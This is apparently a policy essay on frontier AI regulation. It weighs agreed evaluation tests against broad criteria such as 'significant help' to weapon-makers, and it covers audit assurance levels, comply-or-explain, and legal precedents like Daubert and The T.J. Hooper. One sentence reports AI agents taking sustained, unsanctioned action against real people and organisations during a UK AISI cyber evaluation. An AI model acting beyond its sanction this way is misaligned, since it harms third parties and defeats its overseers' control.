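Developers also have to guess how to comply. A company in doubt can add expensive safeguards that may be unnecessary, or it can release the model without them and hope the regulator takes the lenient view. Where enforcement is weak, a criterion meant to encourage caution could put the careful company at a disadvantage, because it bears the expense and may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

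### Published reasons, precedent and independent assessors

Requiring assessors to publish their reasons is probably the easiest remedy for selective treatment. US courts already review whether government agencies have acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, and Abdu and Jacobs describe this kind of check as a source of legitimacy for decisions by unelected officials. Crude favouritism would be difficult if a regulator had to explain in writing why it blocked one model and cleared another with the same abilities, though subtler favouritism would still be possible.

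Secrecy limits this remedy further. Detailed reasons for calling a model dangerous could help someone misuse it, and governments classify some of the tests. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises a US executive order that uses classified benchmarking and lets one body both set the requirements and verify that models meet them. Outside experts then have no way to catch errors. The proposal would use federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, which could check the evidence even if it stayed secret from the public.

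Precedent would help developers foresee decisions. Suppose a regulator rules that general advice on growing bacteria is acceptable but that step-by-step correction of a novice's failed experiments is not. The next company can compare its model with both cases. After enough rulings, "significant help" would have a fairly definite meaning, even though nobody had managed to define it in advance. But few companies build models this capable, so rulings would accumulate slowly, and a ruling about a chatbot may not help much in judging an agent that can order materials and run laboratory equipment. Clear rulings would also bring back the problem of optimisation, because a company that knows what will pass can aim only for that.

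Independent assessors can reduce the influence of both the developer and the minister. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they can help confirm whether a company's internal tests effectively measure the relevant abilities and risks. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best current third-party assessments lack key features that are standard in more established industries. NPR also reports an estimate of only a few dozen assessors worldwide, and some of them have ties to the companies they assess. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that its access to unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with the developers.

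Even a fully independent assessor may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate response. Outsiders therefore usually cannot confirm that a warning led to anything, though companies may have fixed some of the problems privately or without giving credit.

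Kokotajlo proposes making third-party evaluation compulsory and specifying how extensive it must be. NPR states that no such laws exist, but Illinois has passed one that comes close. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from January 2028 the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, though signing is voluntary. These rules should give assessors more bargaining power. An assessor with 20 days instead of four could examine much more thoroughly how a model helps novices, but would still have to decide how much help was significant.

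## The case for an agreed minimum with a wider duty above it

Under the third position, the agreed test sets a minimum and the wider criterion sets a further duty. If the limit on the biology questions is 70 and a model scores 74, the developer must add safeguards, with no need to debate what "significant" means. If the model scores 61, the developer has met the minimum but still has a duty not to release a model that gives weapon-makers significant help in ways the questions don't cover.

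It is hard to decide what should happen when the test and the duty conflict. One approach lets developers depart from the test if they explain why. Another treats a pass as evidence of safety until someone produces better evidence. A third starts with guidance and turns the parts that work into formal requirements.

### Departures that a company must explain

The UK has run a "comply or explain" scheme for the governance of listed companies for over thirty years. Its Corporate Governance Code contains broad principles and more detailed provisions. Companies must apply the principles but can either comply with a provision or explain why they haven't, according to the *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* by the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator responsible for the code. *Latest guidance from the UK accounting watchdog*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey, adds that the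 regulator expects a company to describe what it did instead and how this serves the underlying principle.

The broad duty is therefore compulsory under the code, but companies can depart from the detailed rules. In the biology case, the law would forbid significant help to weapon-makers, and the question set would be the normal way to show compliance. A company whose model scored 74 could argue that the model knew textbook facts but could not correct a failed experiment, and submit a trial with novices as evidence. This would let some safe models pass, but it would also weaken the minimum, because a company could avoid it by arguing persuasively.

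The code's record is mixed. KPMG's *Moving away from comply or else* (2024) cites a regulator's 2023 review, which found that well over half of companies departed from at least one provision, usually with no explanation or a poor one. KPMG also reports a common complaint that the scheme had become "comply or else". These two problems may reinforce each other, since a company has little reason to write a careful explanation if investors will hold the departure against it anyway. In new guidance, FRC (2026) told investors that a well-reasoned departure "is not a governance failure", and Deloitte's *Newsflash* notes that the regulator wants them to treat departures with less suspicion. That the regulator still has to ask for this after three decades suggests that investors have not been reading the explanations with an open mind.

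Investors can read an explanation and sell their shares if they dislike it, but the people whom a biological weapon would harm have no such option. A full explanation might also contain details that nobody should publish. A regulator or auditor would therefore have to read it before the model's release, because a bad explanation discovered afterwards could mean serious harm. The scheme then looks more like a system of approvals.

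### A presumption that contrary evidence can overturn

A pass can also shift the burden of proof. If the model scores 61, the regulator must presume it is acceptable unless someone produces evidence of danger, such as a trial in which novices did much better with the model than without it. EU product law gives a similar presumption to products that follow certain European consensus standards. The developer still can't be sure of the final verdict, but it knows the regulator can't stop a release because of unease alone.

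A presumption is effectively a licence if nobody can obtain the evidence to challenge it, and outside researchers usually cannot test an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, does not propose a presumption, but two of its ideas would help. Certificates would list the conditions they depend on, including the model version, the safety settings and how the company releases the model, and would lapse or drop a grade when one of these changed materially. A challenger would then only have to show that the model had changed since the audit. According to the proposal, people do not yet agree on how large a change should count.

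The second idea is that auditors, like financial auditors, would draw an adverse inference if a company refused them access to its model without a good reason. A developer therefore could not protect its presumption of safety by withholding evidence.

Some people would go further and shield a company from lawsuits once it had passed the agreed test. According to the proposal, the case for a shield is strongest where users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented, and a broad shield should not be given in exchange for a shallow audit. In the biology case, a broad shield would block claims that the wider duty is supposed to allow, such as those from people harmed through hands-on laboratory help that the test questions had left out.

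### Practices that begin as guidance

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a 12 October post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is an early step on the staged path. It follows the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. It sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent and offers to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

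UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. A test that decides whether a company may release a model comes too late to prevent harm during an evaluation, and evaluators need some guidance on such harm before a committee has finished deliberating.

Trying a practice before agreeing on it also leads to a better agreement. Suppose guidance recommends a trial with novices and five companies run one. They might learn that 20 participants are too few, or that success at one laboratory task predicts success at most of the others. A committee could then specify the number and the task with some confidence. Internet engineers worked in much the same order, approving protocols only after seeing working versions.

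But companies can choose which recommendations to follow during the trial period, so the practices that last long enough to become formal requirements may be the cheap ones. A regulator could counter this by asking companies to report which practices they tried and abandoned, and why.

Naming the next step in advance also helps. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary too, but the government announced from the start that it would use the code to help create a global standard with baseline security requirements at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. AISI's phrase "could later inform" is much less definite.

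### What auditors would judge beyond fixed tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest account of what the wider layer might involve. Outside auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would assess its systems and practices using information that the public cannot see. (Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR, and would probably gain work from the plan.)

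The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The co-authors compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They reported that it covered every incident except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. The comparison is reassuring about past harms, but the database cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The co-authors deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as the loss of human skills.

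Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the rest. A company's public chatbot might score 61 on the biology questions and refuse dangerous requests, while an internal research version refuses nothing. The score would not show that internal version, a filter relaxed a week after the audit, or a stolen copy running without any of the company's safeguards.

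The proposal describes four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that it calls very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could establish | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; they can query several versions of one system | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and some of the system's inner workings | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | $1 million or more |
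| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a determined and well-funded company | Several million dollars a year |

It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 was already feasible in January 2026, and the co-authors thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. Evaluations can still fall short of level 1, which calls for "a few weeks". SecureBio, for example, had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model.

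These levels describe how confident an auditor is, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A law that required level 1 audits would therefore set a minimum amount of scrutiny but no minimum level of safety. According to the proposal, current laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents, so an auditor might truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak policy. As Yoo argued, assessors need something to measure against, such as the biology limit.

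Auditors would start from criteria written in advance, drawn from regulations, consensus standards, good practice and the company's own promises. Experts would write further criteria for newer risks. Auditors would also choose their own measures, decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and widen the inquiry if they found something troubling. They would interview staff to find out whether decisions follow the written policy. After seeing the score of 61, an auditor could ask whether the company tested the version it plans to release, and whether anyone pressed the safety team to approve it early.

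To limit this discretion, the proposal suggests that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. That would give the company some notice, but it conflicts with the auditors' freedom to widen the inquiry later. Auditors could register their plans and still widen the inquiry if they reported any additions separately from the planned checks.

### An invented example of the gain

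Suppose an agreed test covers 60 per cent of dangerous models and catches 95 per cent of those, or 57 per cent of all dangerous models (0.60 × 0.95). It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe models. Suppose a wider review catches 70 per cent of all dangerous models and wrongly flags 15 per cent of safe ones. A regulator acts if either the test or the review flags a model.

If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a dangerous model is

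(1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.43 × 0.30 = 0.129

so together they catch about 87 per cent. A safe model escapes only if neither flags it, so the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (0.98 × 0.85) = 1 − 0.833 = 0.167

or about 17 per cent. Compared with the test alone, the combination catches 30 percentage points more of the dangerous models and raises the false alarm rate about eightfold.

It is generous to assume that the test and the review catch dangerous models independently. Reviewers who read the model's written answers may be good at spotting the dangers the test questions already cover and poor at spotting hands-on help. They may also limit the model's computing budget as the test does, which would hide the same abilities from both. The table assumes 1,000 dangerous models, of which the test catches 570 and the review catches 700 in every case.

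| Where the review does best | Catches among the 570 that the test also catches | Catches among the 430 that the test misses | Total for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| On what the test misses | 313 | 387 | 957 |
| Equally well on both (independent errors) | 399 | 301 | 871 |
| On what the test catches | 513 | 187 | 757 |
| As far as possible on what the test catches | 570 | 130 | 700 |

In the bottom row, the test adds nothing to what the review would have caught alone. False alarms barely improve, because the combined rate must lie between 15 and 17 per cent however much the errors overlap. The regulator could therefore end up with nearly the full number of false alarms and less than half of the gain. The top row suggests that the regulator could avoid this by having reviewers spend most of their time on hands-on laboratory work and other dangers that the test omits, even if they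 then duplicate less of the test.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A company with a launch date and a small safety team will work first on the requirement it knows it will face. Once its model scores below 70, the team may move on to the next product. The wider duty has no score or deadline, so other work keeps displacing it, even if nobody decides to ignore it.

Defenders of this position can reply that successful guidance can raise the minimum. This helps with dangers that someone has already learned to measure, but the newest dangers are still covered only by the wider duty, which companies are neglecting.

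They can also hope that companies will compete to do better. A developer with a level 2 audit could advertise it to businesses, insurers and government buyers, who could not easily judge the model themselves. But *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that some developers do not prioritise business customers and that others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. It recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for health, defence and similar uses, but accepts that this would not reach every developer.

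Enforcement is probably the better answer. Companies treat the minimum as the maximum when they suffer no consequences for doing nothing more. If a regulator acted once against a company whose model had passed the biology test but plainly guided novices through laboratory work, other companies would pay more attention to the wider duty. They would also be less certain how far passing the test protected them.

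### How much of the dispute comes back

Critics can then say that the scheme has all the problems of a vague criterion plus the burden of running a test. Defenders reply that the test settles the clear cases and leaves assessors to argue over the rest. The invented numbers show that the rest could be a large group. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and errors are independent, the test flags 57 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. The review adds about 30 dangerous models and 132 safe ones. About two-thirds of all flags then rest on the reviewers' judgement alone, and most of those flags are wrong.

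Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Blocking 132 safe models to stop 30 dangerous ones would be a serious loss, though perhaps worthwhile if the danger were a pandemic. If a flag from the reviewers only led to a second review by another team, the loss would be much smaller. With the same accuracy and independent errors, the second team would uphold the flags on about 21 of the 30 dangerous models and 20 of the 132 safe ones. Together with the test, the scheme would stop 78 of the 100 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 4 per cent of the safe ones. That is a considerable improvement on the test alone, but the second team would clear nine dangerous models that the first had caught. Two teams with similar training and the same evidence would also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the second review would clear fewer safe models than these figures imply.

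*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a way to measure how serious the disagreement is. An oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and independent watchdogs could publish how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Developers would then have a measured rate of agreement to plan around, which they have never had for the "significant help" criterion. A high rate would not prove that the auditors were right, since they might all miss the same thing.

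Even a low rate of disagreement could be a problem if companies choose their own auditors, because they can pick the lenient ones. According to the proposal, flexible criteria invite this and rigid ones encourage box-ticking. The proposal would standardise the terms of audit contracts and prohibit payment that depends on the result, but it describes these measures as insufficient because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The co-authors called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

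## Whether agreement makes outcomes predictable: evidence from law

Nobody yet knows how often two AI auditors would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Courts have much longer experience of choosing between precise rules, methods that experts accept, and broad duties. Legal scholars have studied the results of some of those choices.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow compares rules with open-ended legal standards partly by their costs. A legislature writing a rule has to decide in advance what people should do, which takes research and argument. After that, people can look up the answer and a court can apply it quickly. A standard such as "take reasonable care" takes almost no work to write, but everyone who wants to comply has to estimate what a court will later decide, and the court has to work out the answer if a dispute arises.

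The better choice therefore depends on how often people will use the law. As an invented example, let a rule cost 100 to write and 1 per use, and an open-ended legal standard 10 to write and 4 per use. After n uses, their total costs are equal when

100 + n = 10 + 4n

which gives n = 30. Below 30 uses the open-ended legal standard is cheaper, and above 30 the rule is. A use is any occasion on which someone has to find out what the law requires, so it includes a company taking advice as well as a court giving judgment.

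Rapid change makes rules less attractive. The table also includes a rule that goes out of date after every 25 uses, so the legislature has to rewrite it each time at full cost.

| Uses | Rule, written once | Rule, rewritten after every 25 uses | Open-ended legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 230 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 410 |

The short-lived rule never becomes cheaper than the open-ended legal standard. Each version of the rule costs 125 over its life, while 25 uses of the standard cost 100. Revising a rule is usually cheaper than writing the first version, so the difference is probably smaller than the table shows.

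A rule also takes more uses to break even when cases differ from one another. If the rule fits only half of the cases, and officials decide the rest individually at a cost of 4, the average cost per use under the rule rises from 1 to 2.5. The break-even point then moves from 30 uses to 60.

The case for an agreed test in AI depends heavily on developers using it while they can still change the model. The technology changes quickly, so a test may need frequent rewriting, and few companies build the most capable models, so there are few releases to use it on. Six companies that each released three models a year would make only 18 release decisions. If they ran the biology questions on each model four times during development and once before release, the test would be used 90 times a year. With the invented costs, a test that experts had to rewrite every year would then cost 190 a year, and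 case-by-case judgement would cost about 360.

These sums leave out the harm from wrong decisions, which matters more than the cost of deciding when the danger is a pandemic. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act in line with a rule when it is cheaper to find out what it requires. Some people will look up a rule but won't pay for advice about an open-ended legal standard. This advantage of rules is smaller for the leading AI developers, who can afford the advice, but even their lawyers can't tell them what "significant help" means if the regulator hasn't decided.

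Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Some complaints about rules apply only to simple rules. The single limit of 70 on the biology questions, for example, is crude. A more detailed rule could make fewer mistakes about which models to stop or clear, but it would take more work to write and use.

### When a clear rule surprises people

Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, argues that Kaplow and many other scholars confuse two kinds of prediction when they assume that people can foresee the effect of a bright-line rule more easily than that of an open-ended legal standard. A lawyer who already knows the facts can easily predict how a court will apply a clear rule. But a person signing a contract doesn't know what facts will arise, has probably never read the rule, and expects the law to match what both sides understood.

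Raban's main example is a contractor who agreed to replace the metal cover of a company's steam turbine and to pay for any "injury to property" arising from the work. A piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor said both sides had understood the clause to cover only third parties' property. Under the traditional rule, a court would have enforced the plain words and refused to hear evidence of what the parties meant, but the California Supreme Court let the contractor present it. Critics said businesses could no longer rely on their contracts. Raban replies that a literal reading would have surprised both parties if the contractor's account was true.

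In another case, a Michigan law barred people from claiming insurance benefits for losses more than a year before they sued. One insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before refusing his claim. The state's highest court applied the law's plain words for the sake of predictability, and limited him to losses from the year before he sued. To protect his earlier benefits, he would have had to sue before he knew the insurer would refuse his claim.

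Raban also discusses a proposal to treat sex without explicit verbal consent as rape if one partner complains. Courts could easily apply this rule, but he argues that it would put people at risk of prison for encounters that both partners had understood as consensual. Courts would also still have to decide whether someone had been coerced into giving verbal consent, which would bring back the vagueness that the proposal was meant to remove.

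Raban's last example is consumer fraud. California bans "unfair or fraudulent" business practices without listing them. In 1962 a court rejected the complaint that this was too vague, because swindlers would always invent something not on a list. Raban thinks honest sellers and their customers can plan better under the vague ban than under a precise one that lets new frauds go unpunished.

Some of the examples support Raban better than others. In the Michigan case, the customer wanted the court to pause the time limit for suing until the insurer refused his claim. That rule would have been as clear as the one the court applied, so the case shows that a legislature can write a bad bright-line rule, but not that a vague rule would have been better. Raban answers this kind of objection by saying that no clear rule can capture some subjects, but a deadline for suing an insurer is hardly one of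 them.

The turbine case depends on how often judges make mistakes. If literal readings contradict what the parties understood in 5 contracts out of 100, a judge who hears outside evidence might correct 4 of those. But a party who regrets a bargain may also persuade the judge to misread one of the other 95. If this happens in 1 case out of 50, total errors fall from 5 to about 3. If it happens in 1 out of 20, they rise to nearly 6. Raban accuses his opponents of assuming facts they haven't shown, but he has no data on these error rates either.

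The consumer fraud example is the most relevant to AI, because a criterion such as "the model must not attack systems it has no permission to touch" works the same way. It covers methods of attack that nobody has thought of, and most people would agree about most cases. Raban argues that vague laws can be predictable when they copy norms that people already share. So in his best examples, agreement makes the outcome predictable even though the wording is imprecise.

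That explanation does much less to support the "significant help" criterion, because biologists share no norm about how much help is too much. Raban also concedes that insurance companies and other sophisticated businesses that deal with the law repeatedly do consider it in advance. AI developers are businesses of this kind, so they would read the limit of 70 and plan around it.

### Two tests for scientific evidence

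American courts have faced a choice closer to the one between agreed tests and wider criteria. Judges must decide which expert evidence a jury may hear, and they have used two main tests.

The older one comes from Frye v. United States, a 1923 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. The defendant wanted to use the result of an early lie detector based on changes in blood pressure. The court refused because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under Frye, a judge decides whether the relevant scientists accept a method and doesn't have to decide whether it works.

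The Frye test leaves a judge to choose the field and decide how much acceptance is enough, even though it sounds like a rule. The court in Frye looked to physiologists and psychologists. If it had looked to professional lie detector operators, it might have found wide acceptance. Critics also complained that a new method can be reliable before scientists have had time to accept it, and that counting supporters is a poor way to judge science. People who favor wider criteria make much the same complaints about agreed AI tests.

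By the early 1990s lower courts were unsure whether Frye still applied, because Congress had enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in 1975 without mentioning it. The public was also alarmed about "junk science", though *The Disappointing History of Science in the Courtroom* (2023) describes this alarm as probably exaggerated. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced Frye in federal courts and that judges had to assess reliability themselves. The Court suggested four main considerations but left the list open: whether scientists can test the theory and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate, and whether the field accepts it.

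Daubert made acceptance one factor among several instead of the whole test. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, objects that judges have to assess "validity" when scientists disagree about what the word means. The Supreme Court later gave trial judges more latitude. In 1997 it told appeal courts to overturn a ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion, and in 1999 it extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including non-scientific testimony.

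A 2000 amendment to Rule 702 required expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and to come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Some judges still left doubts about these requirements to the jury. A further amendment, in force since December 2023, makes clear that the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. Neither amendment made general acceptance a condition.

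The burden of proof would matter just as much for AI. If a regulator used a version of Frye, it would probably have to exclude every biological weapons test, because Bommasani found none with consensus support. The developer could then release the model if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe. Relying on agreement can therefore produce very lax or very strict results, and a developer could predict which only by knowing who has the burden of proof.

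### Whether the choice of test made a difference

State courts can choose their own test, and after 1993 some moved to Daubert while others kept Frye. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) used this variation to study whether the choice of test had practical effects. Most cases settle and trial courts publish few of their decisions, so they looked at which courts defendants chose to litigate in rather than counting rulings.

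A defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, which lawyers call removal, if the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake. All federal courts have used Daubert since 1993, so if Daubert keeps out more of the plaintiffs' experts than Frye does, defendants in Frye states have an extra reason to remove. That reason disappears once a state adopts Daubert, so removals should fall.

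Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut, which switched to Daubert in 1997, with five nearby New York counties that kept Frye. In Connecticut, defendants removed an average of about 0.31 per cent of injury and other tort cases to federal court from 1994 to 1996, and about 0.30 per cent from 1998 to 2000. In the New York counties, the average rose from about 0.57 to 0.71 per cent. Connecticut's rate fell relative to New York's, as one would expect if Daubert were stricter, but the difference was not statistically significant. Defendants removed only about 50 or 60 Connecticut cases a year, so chance could easily have had a large effect.

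They then studied 16 states from 1994 to 2000, allowing for differences between states and between years. Adopting Daubert changed the removal rate by only an estimated 0.005 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.17. The average rate in Frye states was about 0.8 per cent, so the interval includes a fall of a fifth. Many of the cases they counted were car accidents and other disputes that defendants could never have removed, which would also make a real effect harder to detect.

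Cheng and Yoon concluded that the choice of test probably made no practical difference, and that Daubert had mattered mainly by alerting judges everywhere to bad science. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup et al., 2002) similarly found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts, based on 372 federal and 321 state appeal decisions in criminal cases from 1988 to 1999. Judges wrote more about reliability after Daubert but seldom discussed the new factors.

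In *The Stricter Standard*, Jurs and DeVito (2013) studied removal rates again, using about four million cases from 1990 to 2000, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that defendants in Frye states removed more cases after the federal courts adopted Daubert, and fewer after their own state adopted it too. They also said that Cheng and Yoon had miscalculated their rates. When they repeated the Connecticut comparison with what they considered the right cases, the fall in removals was statistically significant.

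Jurs and DeVito probably have the stronger case. Their result points in the same direction as the Connecticut figures, and the earlier national study could easily have missed a small effect. Their evidence is somewhat weaker for the federal change than for the states, because all the federal courts switched at once, which makes it harder to separate the effect of Daubert from that of anything else that happened around 1993. Both studies also measure how defence lawyers expected judges to rule rather than the rulings themselves, though lawyers have good reason to predict rulings correctly.

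Neither study shows which test is more predictable. A judge who excluded every expert would be very strict and completely predictable. To measure predictability, researchers could give the same expert reports to many judges, ask half to apply Frye and the other half to apply Daubert, and see how often the judges in each group agreed. They could also ask lawyers to forecast the rulings.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the wider test's effects were hard to predict at first. Jurs and DeVito point out that the Supreme Court expected Daubert to let in more evidence than Frye. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision as a defeat for business, but in practice it seems to have helped corporate defendants. If the judges who wrote the criteria misjudged their effect, companies were unlikely to predict it better. Cheng and Yoon found that removals from state to federal court dropped in several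 Midwestern states around 1993 and recovered by 1997. They speculate that some defendants preferred the state courts they knew until they had seen how federal judges used the new test.

Judges also seem to have gone back to relying on general acceptance when they could. In a 2001 survey that Cheng and Yoon describe, state judges rated it the most useful of the Daubert factors, and showed a poor understanding of error rates and of what makes a theory testable. A study of 399 federal opinions found that acceptance still played a critical part in decisions. An AI regulator with a wide mandate and few specialists might likewise give most weight to whichever tests its staff had heard experts praise. The developer would then be judged by an agreed test in practice, but wouldn't know in advance which one.

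### An industry's usual practice

Negligence law deals with a less formal kind of agreement. When someone sues over an accident, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the defendant often replies that everyone in the business does the same. If courts always accepted this defense, companies could predict the outcome by looking at what their competitors do.

In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court in New York held that following an industry's usual practice does not always amount to reasonable care. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. They had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that led other tugs to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a receiver was cheap and would have prevented the loss. He reasoned that usual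 practice was often good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Malpractice law, by contrast, largely holds doctors to the customs of their own profession, as Frakes and Jena note. Judges and juries know little about surgery, and their colleagues' practice at least gives doctors something definite to follow. But customs vary from place to place, and for a long time many states judged doctors by what other local doctors did.

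In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Frakes (2013) examined whether doctors responded when states replaced local custom with national practice as the test. Frakes compared how often doctors in each state used various treatments and diagnostic procedures with how often doctors used them nationally. After a state adopted a national rule, the gap shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. For example, if surgeons nationally performed an operation on 20 patients in every thousand, a state's rate of 30 would have fallen to between 25 and 27, and a rate of 10 would have risen to between 13 and 15.

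Frakes et al. (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same pattern in county surgery rates, which moved towards the national rate after the change. The effect was larger in rural counties, perhaps because rural customs had differed more from national ones, or because rural doctors had known less about national practice before the law gave them a reason to learn about it.

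These are large effects for a change in the wording of a legal test. Frakes and Jena contrast them with the limited effects of better-known reforms, such as limits on the damages patients can win. Those reforms change how much a doctor may have to pay, but not the care the law requires. For AI, this suggests deciding what developers have to do may matter more than adjusting the fines.

More uniform treatment isn't necessarily better treatment. If surgeons across the country operate too often, a national rule will push those in the cautious states toward doing the same. Similarly, if the law required only an agreed AI test such as the question set, developers that had been running expensive trials with novices might drop them, while those that had done nothing would improve.

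The medical approach would also suit AI less well than it suits medicine. Hundreds of thousands of doctors contribute to medical custom, and no hospital can change it alone. A handful of companies would set the custom for testing frontier models, and each would know that a cheaper practice would lower the legal standard for all of them. The T.J. Hooper is a better guide here. A developer could point to an agreed test as evidence of reasonable care, as Mueller and Yoo expect, but a court could still find that the whole industry had ignored a cheap and obvious precaution.

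But Judge Hand had an easier case than an AI regulator would. Radios were already on sale, some tugs had them, and those tugs had escaped the storm. A court could reason the same way if one developer's trial with novices had exposed a danger that its rivals' question sets missed. It would have much less evidence to rely on if nobody had yet invented a good test.

### What depends on courts and precedent

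Kaplow's comparison of costs applies to AI evaluation with little change, because someone has to pay for writing and applying criteria whether or not a court is involved. The effect Frakes found should have the same direction in AI evaluation, since developers also respond to legal standards. Its size might be quite different, because doctors have a settled professional practice to copy and AI evaluators mostly don't.

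Open-ended legal standards depend much more on courts, because people learn what "reasonable care" means largely from earlier rulings. In the invented example, suppose that precedent cuts the cost of each use from 4 to 2 after the first 20 uses. The standard then costs 90 for the first 20 uses and 2 for each one after that, and the break-even point rises from 30 uses to 50. Without published rulings, each use still costs 4. A regulator that keeps its reasons secret for fear of helping weapon-makers would therefore lose much of the benefit that courts get from experience.

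Appeal courts defer to trial judges on expert evidence, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about similar experts and both decisions can stand. Cheng and Yoon suggest that reformers who want the choice between Frye and Daubert to have more effect should ask for stricter review on appeal. An AI regulator would also have to decide how strictly to review disputed findings. A panel that examined each one afresh would make verdicts more consistent, but it would delay releases and need more of the few people who can judge a biology trial.

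Large companies can also influence an open-ended legal standard before anyone applies it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser modelled firms that have to act before a regulator decides how much care to require. A firm that is large relative to its market chooses its precautions partly to affect that decision. Firms can't influence a rule fixed in advance this way, although they can still lobby the people who write it. In AI, if the three leading developers all released models with weak safeguards, a regulator might hesitate to call that unreasonable, because it would then have to act against all three. Open-ended standards also do better in their model when firms can adjust cheaply after misjudging what the regulator will require. A developer can often add a filter to a chatbot in days, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

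Vagueness may have an advantage where enforcement is weak. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, point out that when a government fails to enforce a rule, everyone can see it. If a model scores 74 against a limit of 70 and nothing happens, other developers will conclude that the regulator lacks the staff or the will to act. If the limit is instead "significant" help and the regulator takes no action in a possible violation, other developers can't tell whether it was unable to act or thought the help was trivial, so some will keep complying to be safe. This could be useful to a new regulator with few staff, but it works only because developers can't predict what the regulator will do.

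## Whether standards bodies can agree in time and in enough detail

A regulator that wants developers to be able to predict its decisions has to replace phrases like "significant help" with more precise ones. Governments often leave this to standards bodies, which can draw on engineers from many companies and countries and have established procedures for settling disagreements. But these bodies take years to reach agreement, and their AI standards mostly describe how to test and manage a system, rarely stating how well it must perform.

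### From proposal to publication

Suppose a national standards body proposes that ISO and IEC turn the biology question set, with its limit of 70, into an international consensus standard. The proposal would probably go to their joint subcommittee on AI. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating and 25 observing countries as members. Each country has one vote. Under ISO/IEC's rules, the project then goes through five main stages before publication.

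| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the votes, and at least four or five countries willing to supply experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | None set | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | Countries comment on successive drafts | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
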